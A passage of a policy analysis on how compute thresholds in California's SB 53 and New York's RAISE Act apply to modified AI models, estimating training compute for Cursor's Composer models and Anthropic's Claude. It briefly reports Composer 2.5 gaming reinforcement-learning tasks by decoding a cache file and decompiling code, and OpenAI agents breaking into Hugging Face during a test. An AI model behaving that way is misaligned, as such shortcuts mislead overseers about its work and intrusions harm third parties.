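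Under the final Act the student has about 4 percent of the compute it would need. The one likely exception is the kind of small model that some developers make by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining what is left. The large model would then be the "preceding foundation model", and its original training should count toward the small model's total.

The bottom row is the same throughout because a start-up that spends $6 million falls far below both the $100 million threshold and the final Act's compute threshold. The distillation class would have put little burden on outsiders who copied a lab's model. It would mainly have affected the labs' own smaller models, which they could not have released without a safety protocol. That was sensible, since a lab has the teacher model, the test results and the money to check the student model. The legislature could have kept the class for large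 developers without adding duties for small ones.

### New York in December 2026

The new office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new unit in the Attorney General's office will lead enforcement. It will also work on chatbot safety and digital scams, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

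Companies that modify frontier models must decide by the registration deadline whether inherited compute counts. If it does, a bank with $2 billion in revenue that has fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model has to register, and DIGIT can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The bank would also owe a share of the office's running costs. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that file, which will show whether any of them registered only because they modified someone else's model.

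The statute requires the filing to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The filing does not have to list the company's models or the models they came from, but DIGIT may ask for more. DIGIT can also make rules to implement the Act and consider new reporting requirements. It could use these powers to explain what "substantially modified" means, or to require companies to name the base model behind each release. DIGIT appears to have issued no rule on modification by early December. A rule could not change the 10^26 threshold, which is in the statute, though DIGIT can recommend amendments in annual reports from 2028.

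Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has an exemption for universities. The 2025 version covered any accredited college or university doing academic research. The final Act limits the exemption to institutions in New York State and adds Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model would normally need the exemption only under the inherited-compute reading. In that case, a laboratory in Albany would be exempt but one in Boston would not.

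The Act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help protect the Act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' power to burden interstate trade. The limit may exclude few open-weight models, because running a single downloaded copy in Brooklyn is arguably enough for the Act to apply.

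In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill called the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing models over three years, and require state-licensed examiners to assess them. The bill would return to a spending test, with a threshold that would exclude almost every company that mainly modifies other people's models. DIGIT could limit the compute that developers use for training, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. That would restore some of the control over releases that the legislature gave up in March.

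Illinois has become the third state with such a law. Its SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Federal law could still override all three. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A House draft covered in June by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) was still a discussion draft in mid-November. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws.

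## How the 10^26 count applies to the models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained them with less than 10^26 operations each, although some had advanced what AI can do. Modified models can fall even further below the threshold. Cursor, an AI coding software company, put about three times as much compute into a Chinese open-weight model as the original developer had, and the total was probably only a quarter of 10^26 operations.

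### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the compute figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so a reader could have assumed the figure covered only pretraining. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

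Anthropic's count is therefore close to the one in the statutes, but may not be identical. The post does not mention the operations a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning or to write synthetic training data. If Anthropic left out the attempts, a model it counts as slightly below 10^26 could still be a frontier model under the law. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so there is less doubt about them.

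Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the year's Claude models. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates training compute, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were below the threshold and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, Mythos and Fable make Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of SB 53's duties do not apply to those versions of Opus.

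Under the text in AGORA, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for such a model, whether it was new or substantially modified. Neither the company's safety framework nor the summaries of risk from internal use that large frontier developers send to the state would have to cover it. Reporting a critical safety incident involving the model would be "encouraged, but not required". The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might not cover the model either, because the law defines that risk as coming from frontier models. A company may well publish a safety report for a smaller model anyway, but SB 53 does not clearly penalise it for misstating the model's dangers.

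IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as arguing that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have been reportable in California, because most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe.

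### How much of the training now comes later

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. A lawmaker could have counted only pre-training at that time without much error. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data, which can use a lot of compute that regulations often leave out.

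Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026, reverses the old proportions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

Cursor first continued the pre-training on mostly computer code and finished this phase with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each coding problem several times in a simulated Cursor session.

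The compute used for continued pre-training counts toward the total, although the statutes do not use that term. Continued pre-training further trains an existing model's weights, so it is either fine-tuning or another material modification.

Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in a post, quoted by Digital Applied (2026), that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. That share fell to 15 percent in Composer 2.5, according to a Cursor chart reported in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Kimi K2 accounted for 7.5 percent, Moonshot's development of Kimi K2.5 from K2 for another 7.5 percent, and Cursor's own training for the remaining 85 percent.

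These shares are unlikely to be typical. Cursor started with a base model that took fairly little compute to train, then trained it intensively for one kind of work. A lab that builds a very large general model may spend a much greater share of its compute on the original training run.

Cursor's results suggest that reinforcement learning adds to what a model can do. Some researchers doubt that it adds much, and argue that it mainly makes a model more reliable at choosing solutions it could already find. If that were all it did, the best score among several attempts at the same problem should have stayed about the same during Cursor's training, but it rose along with the average score. This evidence comes from one company's coding tests, but it supports SB 53's decision to count reinforcement learning in full.

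### Composer under each law

Neither Cursor's report nor the shares it published give a total in operations, but the base model allows an estimate. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters in use for each token, the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

Cursor's chart gave the step from K2 to K2.5 the same share as K2 itself, which suggests another 3×10^24 and a total of about 6×10^24 for the base model. Dividing that by the base model's share gives the total for each version of Composer:

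Composer 2: 6×10^24 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4×10^25

Composer 2.5: 6×10^24 ÷ 0.15 = 4×10^25

The table applies the bills' tests to these estimates. The costs assume the same $2 per chip-hour as before.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the base model | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| Compute added by Cursor | 1.8×10^25 | 3.4×10^25 |
| Cost of Cursor's part | $26 million | $49 million |
| Cursor's compute as a share of the original | 300 percent | 567 percent |
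| Past SB 1047's 25 percent line of June 2024? | Yes | Yes |
| Past both of SB 1047's final fine-tuning limits? | No | Probably |
| Covered model under the final SB 1047? | No | No |
| Frontier model under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act? | No | No |

In August 2024, Mowshowitz expected few modifiers ever to reach SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Less than two years after the bill's veto, Cursor, which makes coding software, seems to have used slightly more than that to train Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, another company's model. The fine-tuning test still would not have applied, because Kimi K2.5 had only 6 percent of the compute needed to be a covered model. Composer 2.5 would not have been a derivative either, so neither company would have had duties for it. If Kimi K2.5 had been covered, Cursor would probably have become a developer with the full set of duties.

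The result is the same under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, but the reasoning is simpler. Both versions of Composer are below 10^26 operations even when all the training is included, so it doesn't matter whether the base model's compute counts toward the modifier's total.

These estimates rely on second-hand accounts of what Cursor disclosed, but the result would change only if the real total were more than four times the estimate for Composer 2, or two and a half times the estimate for Composer 2.5. A large error would most likely come from the attempts generated during reinforcement learning. Cursor generates them on separate machines from those that adjust the weights, and it is unclear whether its published shares cover both sets of machines.

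If the base model had been somewhat larger, at 1.6×10^25 operations, and Cursor had again supplied 85 percent of the total, the finished model would have used about 1.07×10^26 operations. That is above the 10^26 threshold, so the model would be a frontier model if it was general enough to be a foundation model. Cursor might dispute that it was general enough, since it describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. But Cursor itself would have used only about 9.1×10^25 operations, so on the better reading of SB 53 it would not be a frontier developer, and neither would Moonshot.

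Cursor's next model may bring it within the law anyway. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 4×10^26 operations. Cursor could then be a frontier developer because of the new model, with Composer 2.5 still outside the rules for frontier models.

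### Who can check a total?

Outsiders can make the Composer estimate with simple arithmetic, but only because Moonshot and Cursor disclosed figures that neither state required them to publish. Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2. According to BestHub, users identified it, and Moonshot then confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. SB 53 does not require a transparency report to name a base model or give a compute total, so a company could comply and still leave outsiders unable to check whether the next version had crossed the threshold.

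When a company discloses little, outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold. Before Anthropic's announcement, Nesov had estimated that the company initially trained the Opus 4 models with 3×10^26 operations. Afterwards he thought some of them were probably below 10^26, and revised his assumptions about their size, the amount of training data and how efficiently the chips ran.

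Counting is also harder because chips can perform operations at different levels of precision. Cursor trained Composer 2 mainly with 8-bit numbers, which take less work to process than the 16-bit numbers many developers use. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips are usually about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the new Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. The statutes count each operation equally at either precision. Two labs could therefore run the same number of Rubin chips for the same time and have totals that differ more than fourfold, so an auditor would need to know the precision as well as the chip-hours.

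Cursor was relatively well placed to learn the base model's total training compute. It used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership that Moonshot had authorised, and could have asked for the figure as part of the deal. A company that only downloads the weights has no such leverage, and neither California nor New York requires the original developer to provide the figure if that developer is abroad and below the threshold.

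California's Attorney General could try to obtain a modifier's records in an investigation or lawsuit, and perhaps those of the company that rented it the chips. Records held by an original developer in China would be much harder to get. If the state cannot establish how much compute went into the base model, it may be unable to prove that a modified model is a frontier model, unless the modifier's own training used more than 10^26 operations.

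Better records would help with the modifier's part. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log each job's chip-hours, type of chip and purpose, and let auditors check the logs. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same logs could be used to total training compute. They think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for Composer, but not for a model at 9.8×10^25. One company's logs also wouldn't cover training that another company had done earlier.

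Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators inspect its internal systems and data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it wants them to monitor how it allocates compute, among other things. This could make the public more confident in claims like the one of 4 December. But the arrangement is Anthropic's own, and companies that mainly modify other people's models may have less reason to adopt one.

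### California's review of the definitions

The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations on SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are due by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

The department must take five things into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
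3. whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
4. how simple it is to work out who and what is covered;
5. whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The first item could have the greatest effect. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The European Union's AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2024, is also relevant, but California does not have to follow it.

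The current definition does well on the third and fourth items for a company that trains its own model, because the company usually plans the size of a run in advance. It does much worse for a company that modifies a base model without knowing what went into it. On the fifth item, outsiders cannot verify either company's total without access to its records.

The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions through an online form and said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. According to IT之家, Anthropic began recommending a lower threshold after this deadline, in June, and did not disclose its own models' compute until December. The department can still consider the disclosure, because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*,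 the register entry for the review, lists the due dates but no filed report.

On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a report by the Government Operations Agency with a separate set of proposals. The agency recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also wants the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

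The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI companies". If lawmakers took this literally, the standards could cover Cursor and even the start-up with the chemistry papers, whatever their training compute. If they used SB 53's definitions instead, the standards would have the same gaps as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

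Independent testing might eventually make compute totals easier to verify too. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work under two recently signed laws: SB 813, on organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Auditors could check a developer's training records while testing its model, if the state gave them the right to see those records.

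### A lower threshold or a different test?

Heim and Koessler, who argued in 2024 for using compute as a first filter, also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and use other metrics alongside them. Anthropic's disclosure is a good reason to update them. McCandlish explained that Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. The company now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for models from large AI developers.

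With that change, Kimi K2.5, at about 6×10^24 operations, would still be below the threshold, but Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would be above it. Cursor's own training of each Composer model would also exceed 10^25 operations, so Cursor would meet the compute test for a frontier developer whichever way a court read the definition. The duties would fall on the company that did most of the training, though the heavier ones would depend on its revenue. Digital Applied reports that Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, which does not establish its total revenue for that year. If revenue stayed at that rate throughout 2026, it would be well above the $500 million limit for 2027.

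David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and give well-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At the chip price used here, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could spend. His objection is therefore reasonable if every developer above the threshold has to meet the full requirements, but it is much weaker against a rule that reserves the expensive duties for companies with large revenues, as SB 53 does.

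Sacks also argued that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Four days later, Anthropic's figures showed that his estimate was far too high for most of its recent models, including some at the frontier. The estimate may be closer for the next generation, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5×10^27. McCandlish expects the lower threshold that Anthropic is proposing to affect the company more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

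Any fixed threshold will need regular changes, because it can cover more models every year and still miss increasingly capable ones. Epoch AI projects that more and more models will exceed a given compute threshold, so regulators will have to raise it or deal with a large number of qualifying models. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, as Nesov guesses, a developer could now match it with 10^26.

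Modified models show the second problem most clearly. Cursor reported that Composer 2 performed comparably to the best available systems on public coding tests, with about a quarter of the compute of a frontier model. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, was supposed to rebuild features deleted from a program, but it sometimes recovered the answer instead, once by decoding a leftover cache file and once by decompiling Java code. Cursor noticed this with the help of monitoring tools. The behavior was harmless in training, but it shows that later training can teach a model to get around restrictions, which a safety assessment ought to examine.

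McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as the size of a training run. SB 1047's first draft had a rough test like this, covering models likely to perform about as well as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Wiener dropped it in June 2024. Such a test could catch a strong model made cheaply through distillation, as New York's abandoned rule tried to do. But someone modifying a model could not apply the test before training, and companies would argue over which tests to use and how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities.

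Pretraining loss would not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as one measure that labs could use to agree on common limits on progress, but as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. For a model like Composer, pretraining loss would reflect the extra pretraining on code but nothing the model learned afterwards.

Lawmakers could keep the compute count and add a capability test for companies above the revenue threshold. Those companies can afford to test a modified model before release, and the compute count would still give early notice to anyone planning a very large run. Neither measure would cover the start-up that fine-tuned on chemistry papers, because its 6×10^22 operations are less than 1 percent of even Anthropic's proposed threshold and its revenue is small.
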